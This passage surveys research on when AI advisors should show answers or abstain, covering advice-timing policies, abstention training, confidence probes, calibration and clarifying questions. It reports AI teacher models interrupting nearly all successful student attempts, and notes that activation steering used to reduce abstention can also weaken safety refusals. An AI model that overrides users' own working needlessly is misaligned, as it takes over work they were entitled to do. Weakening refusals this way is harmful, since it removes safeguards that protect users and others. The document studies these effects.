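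The experiment compared this policy with four others. In the table, a well-judged choice means showing the advice when the algorithm was closer and withholding it otherwise. The accuracy score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates.

| When people saw the advice | Well-judged choices | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
| At random, on about 30% of cases | 58.4% | 0.755 |
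| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer | 100% | 0.825 |

The learned policy beat advising on every case while giving advice in only 37% of cases. The last row uses the true outcomes, so no real system could match it, but it suggests how much results could still improve with better timing. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with the learned policy. Those people did slightly better than the algorithm when the researchers scored the plain error instead of its square.

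Part of the gain may come from the wording. Under the learned policy, people read that their "current prediction is likely to have high error" and were advised to improve it. People who were shown advice always or at random saw only the algorithm's estimate. The warning probably wasn't the main reason people listened, though, because those who received it adopted 73.5% of the differing advice, only about five percentage points more than people who saw plain estimates at random.

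The learned policy gives a better average, but it also leads people to miss more violations and raise fewer false alarms than constant advice does. Suppose that 33 of 100 defendants will break their terms, and that estimates above 30% count as high risk. At the published error rates, people with the learned policy would miss 17 of the 33 and wrongly flag 15 of the others, while people with constant advice would miss 14 and wrongly flag 25. Constant advice would be the better choice if a miss were more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who considers one kind of error worse than the other has to include that difference in r₀ and r₁ from the start.

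### Fitting the policy to one person

These policies treat all users alike, except that Noti and Chen's policy uses the first answer. If an answer would help half of the users and harm the other half by the same amount, its average value is zero, but the designer could gain by showing it only to the users it would help.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, design an advisor for a particular expert. It uses estimates of where the expert makes mistakes, how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts them, and how much time such a disagreement costs. On a yes-or-no question with equally bad errors, suppose the contradicting advice is right with probability p, the expert accepts it with probability s, and considering it costs a fraction k of an error. Advising is worthwhile when

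s × (2p − 1) > k, or p > 1/2 + k / (2s).

The expert's willingness to listen cancelled out in the bookkeeper's example, but it matters here because even a rejected recommendation takes up time. If ten disagreements are as bad as one error (k = 0.1), an expert who accepts 80% of contradictions should get advice only when it is more than about 56% likely to be right. For an expert who accepts 20%, the threshold is 75%. An expert who accepts only 10% isn't worth interrupting even when the advice is certain to be right.

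The researchers tested the advisor on simulated experts. One expert was right about heart disease in 90% of men and 60% of women but was almost equally sure of every diagnosis. When the advisor contradicted this expert, 65% of the cases were women, although most of the patients were men. The advisor also picked advice with high stated confidence because this expert was hard to persuade. The expert accepted its advice on women nearly twice as often as advice from a conventional advisor that commented on every case.

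Choosing advice partly because it will persuade is risky if the stated confidence is misleading. In a second simulation, missing a disease was treated as three times as bad as a false alarm. When the advisor contradicted the expert, its stated confidence averaged 87%, but it was right only 35% of the time. The stated confidence was a rule's accuracy across all the patients it covered, but a skilled expert mostly disagrees with a rule where the rule is wrong. The advice still reduced total harm because it caught missed diseases, but the expert made 17.6% more errors than without advice. A real expert who noticed how often the advice was wrong would probably stop believing the percentages.

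Such an advisor also needs a record of each expert's decisions before it can start. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a system that starts with no information about the person and learns as they work. For each new question, one version finds the most similar questions the person has already answered, compares the person's error rates with each kind of help, and picks the kind with the lowest rate. It adds a bonus for kinds it has seldom tried, so that it keeps testing them.

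Eighty people tried Modiste or one of several fixed policies. Thirty of them labelled 100 animal pictures each, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's labels. The researchers had degraded the pictures so that each kind of help failed on different animals, and people using this version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than those using any alternative. The other 50 answered 60 questions each on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without an answer from an early OpenAI language model. They did better with Modiste than alone, but no better than when they were always shown the model's answer.

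That second result is closer to what a language model's users would experience. Most participants did better with the model throughout, so there was little to gain from choosing when to show its answers. Modiste did learn to withhold answers to mathematics questions, where the model was weak, from many people who were good at mathematics. The comparison covers only the last 10 questions from 10 people per policy, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

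### What is missing in an open conversation

All of these methods rely on tasks with a fixed set of answers. The emails were fraudulent or legitimate, the risk estimates went from 0% to 100%, and Modiste requires feedback right after each answer on whether it was correct. But the bookkeeper may ask how to describe the roof work in a letter to the tax office. That question has many acceptable answers, and there is no single moment when somebody marks hers right or wrong.

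V can be defined without a list of answers, since the theorem holds for any error measure that is never negative. A designer could use the amount of tax misreported, or an expert's score for the finished letter. With such measures, the designer couldn't split errors by the true answer, but could still use the simpler method with one model for each group. The practical difficulty is the cost of scoring enough letters written with and without help. Besides showing or withholding an answer, an assistant in a conversation could give a hint, a source or half an answer, and each would need its own estimate.

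A chat assistant also rarely knows what the user would have answered. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5.2, watch a weaker model work through 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. The models acted as teachers and could interrupt once. They did so on 90% of the problems, usually within the first fifth of the student's reasoning, and GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Telling the teachers to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

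When the teachers could first see the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the successful attempts. A real assistant won't know whether the user is right, so it can't expect to do that well. But Noti and Chen's policy had only the person's first answer, without knowing whether it was correct, and was still right about when to advise 74% of the time. Asking the bookkeeper "What would you do?" before answering could therefore be useful, at least on questions where an error would be expensive.

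Her general record is a poor substitute, because she doesn't choose her questions at random. She may be right on 70% of all roof and skylight questions but on only 45% of those she asks the assistant. The assistant's break-even point would then be 45%, and a policy based on her overall record would withhold many answers that would have helped. In most of these experiments, the system abstained by not volunteering advice. The bookkeeper, however, has asked for advice, and h₀ may be lower for someone whose request the assistant has just turned down.

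Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment gradually moved their first estimates closer to the algorithm's, so the learned policy advised them less often. Their estimates hardly became more accurate, so some of this shift was imitation. People who always saw the advice almost stopped giving estimates of 0%, which the algorithm never gave. People without advice gave that estimate 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. People advised by the learned policy continued to give it.

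*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) points out that assistance can hurt at first and help once people learn to use it, or help at first and then lose its effect. An estimate of its value based on first-time users may therefore have the wrong sign a month later.

A policy that minimises immediate error can prevent people from learning. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from up to three tests. The doctor gives far too much weight to the first test, which is the most informative, but weighs the second correctly and only slightly overweights the third. The doctor's expected squared error is 0.0925 if an algorithm shows only the second and third tests, and 0.2525 if it shows all three, so the policy that minimises immediate error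 hides the first test.

Suppose the doctor learns the right weight for a test after using it once. If the algorithm keeps hiding the first test, the error stays at 0.09 from the second patient on. If it shows all three tests, the error falls to zero. Hiding the test gives a lower total error after two patients (0.1825, compared with 0.2525 when it is shown) but a higher one after three (0.2725, compared with 0.2525). Real people learn more slowly, and only if they find out what happened to the patient. The bookkeeper could also get better at skylights by seeing answers that she misapplies at first, if somebody eventually tells her which returns were wrong.

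An assistant could keep its estimates current by occasionally doing the opposite of what its policy recommends and recording how the user does. If it picks cases where the estimated value of showing its answer is close to zero, the switch makes little expected difference to the user's accuracy. A small change in the user's skill should also change the decision in these cases, so they are useful to test. The assistant would still need to test other cases occasionally, in case the user's skill or use of advice has changed by more than the policy expects.

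## Setting a language model's threshold to suit its user

Suppose a developer has worked out that the bookkeeper should see an answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. The developer still has to get a language model to apply that threshold. Models have no built-in setting for this, and whether a model writes "I don't know" depends on its training, its instructions and the conversation so far.

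### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. They prove that the model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

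Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues stress that a finished model need not make them, because it can abstain. But most tests don't penalise errors, so guessing raises a model's score. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts.

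They conclude that adding more tests for made-up facts won't help much while the main tests reward guessing, and they want developers to write the penalty for errors into the existing tests. They identify an incentive to guess, but don't measure how much guessing it causes. Users' ratings may also contribute, because users can rate false answers above abstentions.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

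Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models of late 2025 would adjust to a stated scoring rule. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions, either with no mention of scoring or with a note stating how much credit an abstention would earn. The researchers also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

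| Model | Question only | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the consistency check helped about as much or more. The scores imply that, when no rule was stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%. The check also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the safer version lower.

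The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, so a developer who writes "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" can't count on 75% accuracy.

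### Estimating confidence from outside

A developer can instead let the model answer every question, estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and withhold those below a cut-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare four estimates:

- the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer
- the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true
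- semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times
- the output of a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right

The first method takes the least computation and was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy requires the model to generate several answers to every question. A probe adds almost no computation once it is running, but the developer needs questions with known answers to train it.

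### Training the model to abstain

Other methods train the model to decide when to abstain. R-Tuning finds training questions that the model gets wrong and teaches it to answer them with "I don't know". TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

In theory, the developer can set the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r and the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, so the model should answer when

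p > (1 + r) / 2.

Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with these rewards and found that coverage hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the questions in a trivia test.

They tried three models on three tests, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, it varied by 7 points in the wrong direction: the model answered most often when the reward for abstaining was highest. A developer who wanted a cautious assistant for one bookkeeper and a less cautious one for another would have to train two models, and might find that they behaved the same.

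### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Zhang and colleagues' own method, called TAPS, keeps the two jobs apart:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.
2. Collect the trained model's answers to questions with known answers, and fit a probe to predict which are right.
3. For each new question, have the model write an answer and the probe give it a score.
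4. Show the answer if the score is at or above a cut-off, and otherwise abstain.

The first step teaches the model to guess, which Kalai and colleagues criticize. Here the guesses do less harm because the user sees only those that pass the filter. The developer has to fit the probe after this training, because the training often weakens the model's signs of uncertainty.

To compare TAPS with training a model to abstain, the researchers split the improvement into two parts. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects 8 of those answers but spoils 3 that were right. The system abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. That leaves

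40 − (8 − 3) − 24 = 11

errors among 70 answers, or about 16%. The 5 come from answering better, and the 24 from choosing well what to withhold.

On average, 84% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. Filtering the original model's answers by semantic entropy, with no further training and at the same coverage, gave 85%. Learning to abstain therefore gave TruthRL no advantage in choosing what to withhold. Its lower error rate came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training also provides.

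The next table shows the average share of answers that were wrong. Each row compares the methods at the same coverage, which is that of the model trained to abstain. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning in which the value of abstaining changes during training.

| Trained to abstain | That model | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
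| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. Across all three versions of TruthRL, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, on which TAPS led by 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse. All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answered short factual questions from memory.

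The better argument for TAPS is that the developer can move the cut-off at any time without retraining. Filtering a model that has already learned to abstain gives less control, because the filter can lower coverage but can't restore answers the model never gave.

### Choosing the cut-off for one person

A probe's score may rank answers well without being a true probability, so the developer has to use questions with known answers to check how often answers with each score are correct. Average accuracy isn't enough to set the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 tax questions, the assistant was right on 82% overall, but on only 60% of the 20 it was least sure about. Suppose the bookkeeper is right on 70% of every group. A developer who compared only the averages would show her every answer, but she would get 14 of those 20 right on her own and only 12 by following the assistant.

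The cut-off should therefore fall where the accuracy of the answers just above it equals her break-even point. That point can differ between roof repairs and skylights, and an external filter can use a different cut-off for each.

### Steering and early stopping

Developers can also change how often a model abstains by altering its activations directly. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) took 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they concerned something real, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of question, which they called a "direction". Adding this direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less.

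Adding the direction also made the model abstain more on questions it could answer. Itai and colleagues found similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and changing one kind of abstention affected the others. A developer who used this method to make the bookkeeper's assistant answer more tax questions could also weaken its safety refusals.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) stop such a model when its reasoning contains unusually many phrases such as "impossible to determine". The system can then abstain or ask the user for more information.

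To set the limit, the researchers run the model on answerable questions and record the highest density of phrases expressing doubt in each run. With 99 questions and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th of those values in ascending order. If a new question is answerable and comes from the same source as the 99, the chance of wrongly stopping the model is at most 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unanswerable questions the system catches, and a model that is confidently wrong may never express doubt.

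### How well current models abstain

The leading models have improved considerably in the past year on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which tests difficult factual knowledge. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that gives equal numbers of each scores 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. In a late-2026 version of the ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

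These scores depend on both knowledge and abstention. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions, the highest share of any model, so its score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22% and abstained on about 10%. If it had answered that 10% and got them all wrong, it would have scored about 10 points lower, at 36.

The same ranking reports how often models give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. In an earlier version of *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is too small to store many facts. A low rate of made-up answers doesn't make a model useful unless it also answers a fair number of questions.

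Kalai and colleagues point to a similar "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on that model's tests. It gives +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, which sets the threshold at 50%. The bookkeeper who needs a 70% threshold would want a heavier penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank right answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last, but don't quantify the differences.

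Abstaining seems to be harder for models that carry out tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 of them on when to act and when to stop. None reached 60% on a measure that requires both skills, and on average they acted correctly 21 points more often than they abstained correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same combined score, but Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and abstained correctly 65.4% of the time, while Claude's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. Models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only involved looking something up. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so the figures may understate what the best models can now do.

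### Training on a listener's reaction

Most of these methods aim to make the system abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. They ignore how the user will react to the wording, although a doubtful answer does less damage when it sounds unsure. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on both whether an answer was right and whether a listener would believe it.

One model, the speaker, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and put its confidence into words. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers deleted the answer itself from the text, so that the listener had to judge by the wording. They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

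right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted.

They used this ranking to build about 14,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same question, and trained the speaker to make the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. In the ranking, misleading the listener is worse than failing to convince them. But because the training uses only the order of the responses, it has no penalty that a developer could raise or lower for a particular user.

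One of the models, Mistral-7B, went from abstaining on 0.8% of test questions to 25%, although no training example contained an abstention. It also hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. Training the same model only on whether its answers were right made the listener's confidence a much poorer guide to accuracy, so including the listener's reaction in training helped.

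The researchers then asked five people to accept or reject answers to 100 trivia questions, telling them that the answers came from a teammate. They left out questions whose answers the participants already knew.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. If the test included abstentions at the model's usual rate, part of this gain came from responses with no answer to accept. The study also used only five people and one small model, and participants only judged answers, whereas a person who rejects a wrong answer in practice still has to find the right one.

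The training also affects the model's tone. When asked what month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone annoying. It could also make them more reluctant to question a wrong answer.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends the idea to longer texts. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if a reader of its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose the assistant writes a page about the roof, and the bookkeeper uses it to estimate the chance that each cost is deductible. About 60% of the costs to which readers like her give a 60% chance should turn out to be deductible.

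The training can use a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that people do best by stating their real beliefs. One example is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the bookkeeper says there is a 60% chance that the cost is deductible, her penalty is 0.16 if it is and 0.36 if it isn't. The model learns to write text that keeps readers' penalties low, which could mean stating a doubt, leaving out an uncertain detail or explaining a fact more clearly.

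More recent work trains assistants over whole conversations with simulated users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant this way to clarify what a user wants. It puts more weight on testing with real people, noting that an earlier system, UserRL, reported only a preliminary study with five participants.

### Simulated listeners and real people

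In LACIE, the simulated listener predicted only part of what people did. After training, the listener accepted far fewer of Mistral-7B's right answers (55%, down from 76%), while people accepted almost as many as before (81%, down from 84%). The listener's figures also count abstentions against the model, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The main purpose of the training was to reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, and the listener predicted that drop better.

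The bookkeeper, unlike this listener, can use what they already know and look things up, and these differences probably matter more. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew, and excluded people who knew the answer. But in Papantonis and Belle's salary experiment, people's reliance on the classifier depended more on their own confidence than on the classifier's.

The user also learns from experience, as people did in Li and Steyvers' game, while the simulated listener treats every answer as if it were the first. The listener never sees the answer itself, so it can't be swayed by one that sounds plausible.

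Developers could check a simulated listener with little effort by running it through experiments already done with people. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI only slightly. A simulated listener that rejects most hedged answers would be far too sensitive to hedging, and a model trained on its reactions would learn to rely on hedges that real users mostly ignore.

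Even with an accurate simulation, designers would still have to decide what the training should aim for. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices practised making probability judgements with an AI that was about 94% accurate. The researchers displayed the AI's confidence in one of three ways, then tested people without the AI. The display that best matched the AI's real accuracy wasn't the best for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves. If the bookkeeper will often have to decide alone, a model trained to improve her immediate forecasts may not teach her the most.

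### Confidence that fits what the person knows

An assistant's confidence can be right on average and still mislead a user who has information the assistant lacks. Suppose the assistant gives the probability that a cost is deductible this year, and the bookkeeper has seen the invoice but the assistant hasn't. The table shows how often the cost is deductible, with 100 cases in each cell.

| | She doubts it is deductible | She thinks it is deductible |
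|---|---|---|
| Assistant says 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Assistant says 80% | 90% | 70% |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, since the rows average 60% and 80%. Her own judgement is informative too, since the columns average 65% and 75%. But when she thinks the cost is deductible, it is less likely to be deductible if the assistant's estimate is 80% than if it is 60%. This could happen if a misleading description of the work made both of them too confident.

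If a wrong deduction loses three times as many points as a right one gains, she should deduct only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The best policy is to deduct in the 80% and 90% cells, which earns 20 + 60 = 80 points. To follow it, she would have to deduct when she is inclined to and the assistant's confidence is 60%, but hold back when it is 80%. A sensible person would not do that without seeing the table. If she never becomes less willing to deduct as her own confidence or the assistant's rises, she can earn at most 60 points.

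*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) gives a condition that prevents this, called α-alignment. Roughly, if the AI's confidence and the person's are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the true probability in the first group should be no more than a small amount α lower than in the second. The paper proves that the person then has a near-optimal policy that never requires her to trust an answer less because confidence has risen. If α is zero, the policy is optimal.

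A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which makes the AI's confidence accurate within groups of cases as well as overall. Here the groups depend on the person's own confidence. In the example, the assistant's confidence would be 40% or 90% when the bookkeeper is doubtful, and 80% or 70% when she isn't. She could then deduct whenever that confidence was above 75%, and earn the full 80 points.

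The assistant needs the user's opinion before it states its confidence, which is another reason to ask her first. It also needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence. The theorem shows that a good policy exists, but real users may not follow it. A later paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), reports that alignment affects how useful the AI's help is.

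### How the conversation moves the threshold

A threshold that works on single questions may shift during a conversation, and even the wording of one question can matter. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked mostly small open models about things that don't exist. The models made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The bookkeeper may be more likely to get an invented rule if she asks how "the skylight allowance" works than if she asks whether it exists.

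Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured the effect of a model's earlier wrong answer. They gave four open models difficult research questions without any sources. They then repeated the questions each model got wrong, this time adding supporting documents and inserting the model's own wrong answer into the conversation. The wrong answer appeared either as an earlier assistant reply ("The answer is...") or as a claim from a user who was certain of it and asked the assistant to confirm it. Some documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, so a model that relied on them should usually have abstained.

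| Change in abstention when the documents lacked the answer | Confident earlier reply | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |
| gpt-oss | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 | not given here | +21.1 points |

The fourth model, Nemotron, almost never abstained under any wording. Gemma abstained on 383 of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the conversation contained a confident wrong answer, Gemma abstained on only 190 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 160. A confident error early in a conversation can therefore make a model much less likely to abstain later.

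Across the four models, when a model committed to an answer, it repeated its earlier error 58.6% of the time if its first reply had been hedged and 81.8% if that reply had been confident. A hedge may therefore be worth including even if the user ignores it, because it also affects the model's later answers.

The rise in abstention when the user insists is harder to interpret. Pagadala and colleagues point out that a model asked to confirm a claim may reply that it can't, which their rule counts as an abstention. The increase may therefore reflect the request for confirmation as much as the pressure from the user. The insisting version also changed the speaker and the wording together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers devised the rule for counting abstentions after seeing the main results, and it relies on recognisable phrases, so it can miss abstentions that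 are worded unusually.

The extra abstentions were appropriate when the documents didn't contain the answer, since the model was declining to confirm a wrong claim. But gpt-oss also abstained more often when the documents did contain the answer, on 8.3% of questions with an insisting user compared with 0.4% without one, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. The user's claim was always wrong in this part of the study, so the results don't show what happens when an insisting user is right.

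A confident but wrong earlier reply lost most of its effect when the documents contained the answer. Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 repeated the error in at most 3% of their responses. Nemotron repeated it in 27.5%, so developers need to test the model they use.

They should also measure abstention partway through conversations, including ones where the assistant has already made a mistake. An external filter might help here if it scored each new answer against the question and documents, but not the earlier turns. It could then flag that the documents don't support what the bookkeeper's assistant told her about the skylight ten minutes ago. Nobody seems to have tested such a filter on conversations like these.

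## After the model declines: rephrasing, clarifying and handing back work

When the assistant tells the bookkeeper "I can't tell how to treat the skylight", she still has a tax return to finish. She can reword the question, search elsewhere, supply a missing detail or do that part herself. Her choice affects her accuracy after an abstention, and therefore when the assistant should show an answer. Laboratory experiments mostly give participants few choices, but a field study of policy researchers shows some of what people do with more freedom.

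### An assistant that gives its reasons

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies AVA, an assistant that answers questions about development policy from a library of World Bank reports and links its claims to the relevant pages. Before AVA shows an answer, a checking model compares each claim in the draft with the passages AVA found. The checking model scores the share of claims with direct support and how well independent sources agree. If either score is too low, or the evidence is too limited for a full explanation, AVA abstains. It briefly explains why and suggests rephrased questions or related topics with better evidence.

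The researchers randomly chose 2,212 of 2,764 registrants to get immediate access and asked the other 552 to wait. They analysed logs from 12 May to 31 August 2025, surveyed participants and interviewed 20 users. Participants came from 116 countries, and more than 95% worked outside the World Bank.

At first, AVA's library held about 50 reports, and AVA abstained on 40–70% of questions. On 9 July, the researchers expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, partly guided by the questions AVA couldn't answer. The abstention rate fell below 10% and stayed there, although the evidence threshold did not change. Most of the early abstentions therefore seem to have come from gaps in the library, which rephrasing the questions could not have fixed.

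The trial can't show whether abstaining helped, because everyone with access used a version that abstained. It also found no significant effect of access on the time people said AI saved them, and only 243 people with access and 121 without completed the final survey. Karnatak and colleagues associate repeated use with saving more time because returning users' reported savings from AI fell by two to three hours a week less than those of one-time users. Their estimates imply that returning users still reported smaller savings at the end than at the start, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant at the usual 5% level.

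### Rephrasing, leaving and reading a personality into it

Most of the 20 interviewees welcomed the abstentions. One called "I don't know" "half of the answer", because it pointed to a gap in the research. Another systematically reworded questions until AVA gave a result, and a third used abstentions to prompt brainstorming. But two saw abstentions as a limitation, and one of the two warned that after enough of them, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

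These reactions probably make abstention look more popular than it was. The interviewees were volunteers, and 73% of AVA's users never came back for a second session. Some may have left because AVA abstained, but people who gave up on it were less likely to volunteer for an interview. Researchers could use the logs to help settle this by comparing how often people reworded a question, and how often they left, after an abstention and after an answer.

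Rewording a question helps when AVA has the evidence but missed it because of the wording, but it is riskier when the evidence doesn't exist. Suppose the checking model wrongly passes an unsupported answer 3% of the time. Someone who tries five wordings has about a 14% chance of getting at least one such answer, if the attempts are independent. The real risk is probably lower because similar wordings will often fail in the same way, but a persistent user still gets extra chances to be misled. An abstention could reduce this risk by distinguishing "I found nothing under that term" from "None of the reports covers this region".

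Several users also described AVA's abstentions as if they came from a person. One imagined AVA as a colleague who was "a bit reserved, a person of few words" and wanted users to think for themselves. Another found "I don't know" rude. A third wanted AVA to be more like a brother and to say that it was still learning about the topic. Saying this might sound kinder, but it would mislead users if nobody planned to add the missing reports.

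The same user concluded from AVA's behaviour that it "does not fabricate". But in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, occasional abstentions didn't make a system's other answers seem more accurate. AVA's users also had page-level citations and already trusted the World Bank, so abstention may have contributed little to their confidence. Karnatak and colleagues warn that such trust could lead people to stop checking, and most interviewees already checked only selected claims.

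### Using a near miss to guide the next question

One user who asked about a particular region got information about another part of the world. They suggested that AVA say it had found nothing for the region, then ask for a year, a mineral, a community or a government agency to narrow the search. Another user wanted suggestions that began "do you mean?" The bookkeeper's assistant could do the same: "I found nothing on skylights, but I found guidance on replacing roof windows. Did the builders replace an existing skylight?"

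This gives her a next step without an unsupported answer. But if the assistant presents the guidance on roof windows too prominently, she may treat it as the answer. The assistant should say how the match differs from her question and ask only for details that could lead to a better match. If the library has nothing on the region, asking the user to specify a year wastes their time. Nahar and colleagues found that giving reasons improved satisfaction when abstentions were rare, but the AVA study did not compare this kind of guided search with a plain abstention.

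### When to ask instead of declining

A clarifying question can resolve a doubt that abstaining would leave in place, provided the user has the missing information. If the client's invoice is somewhere in the files, the assistant should look for it. If only the bookkeeper or her client knows what the builders did, it should ask. If the tax rule itself is unsettled, her answer can't resolve the doubt, so the assistant should abstain or give a hedged answer.

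A single confidence score mixes these cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the model score its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. A doubt score of 0 means the request has exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they haven't stated. The model must ask a clarifying question when the doubt score reaches a threshold.

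The choice also depends on how much time a wrong assumption would waste. Suppose the assistant is preparing the whole return and thinks there is an 80% chance that the builders only patched the roof. If it assumes this and is wrong, the bookkeeper will spend 60 minutes redoing the work. Asking her would take one minute for the interruption, one for her answer and two of delay. If the assistant abstains on the roof, she will need 20 minutes to do that part herself.

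| Option | Expected cost if she knows the answer | Expected cost if there is a 50% chance she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it was a patch | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Ask | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Abstain on the roof | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The 10 minutes are the four for the question, plus half of the 12-minute cost of guessing when she can't answer. In general, let p be the chance that the assumption is right, L the cost of a wrong one, C the cost of a question and r the chance that the user can answer it correctly. If the assistant falls back on its assumption when she can't answer, asking beats assuming when

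r × (1 − p) × L > C.

If she knows the answer, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong assumption is above 4/60, or about 7%. If the mistake would take only five minutes to fix, assuming would lose her one minute on average, so the question isn't worth asking. If a penalty from the tax office made the mistake as bad as losing 300 minutes, assuming would lose her the equivalent of 60 minutes on average, and even abstaining would be better than assuming.

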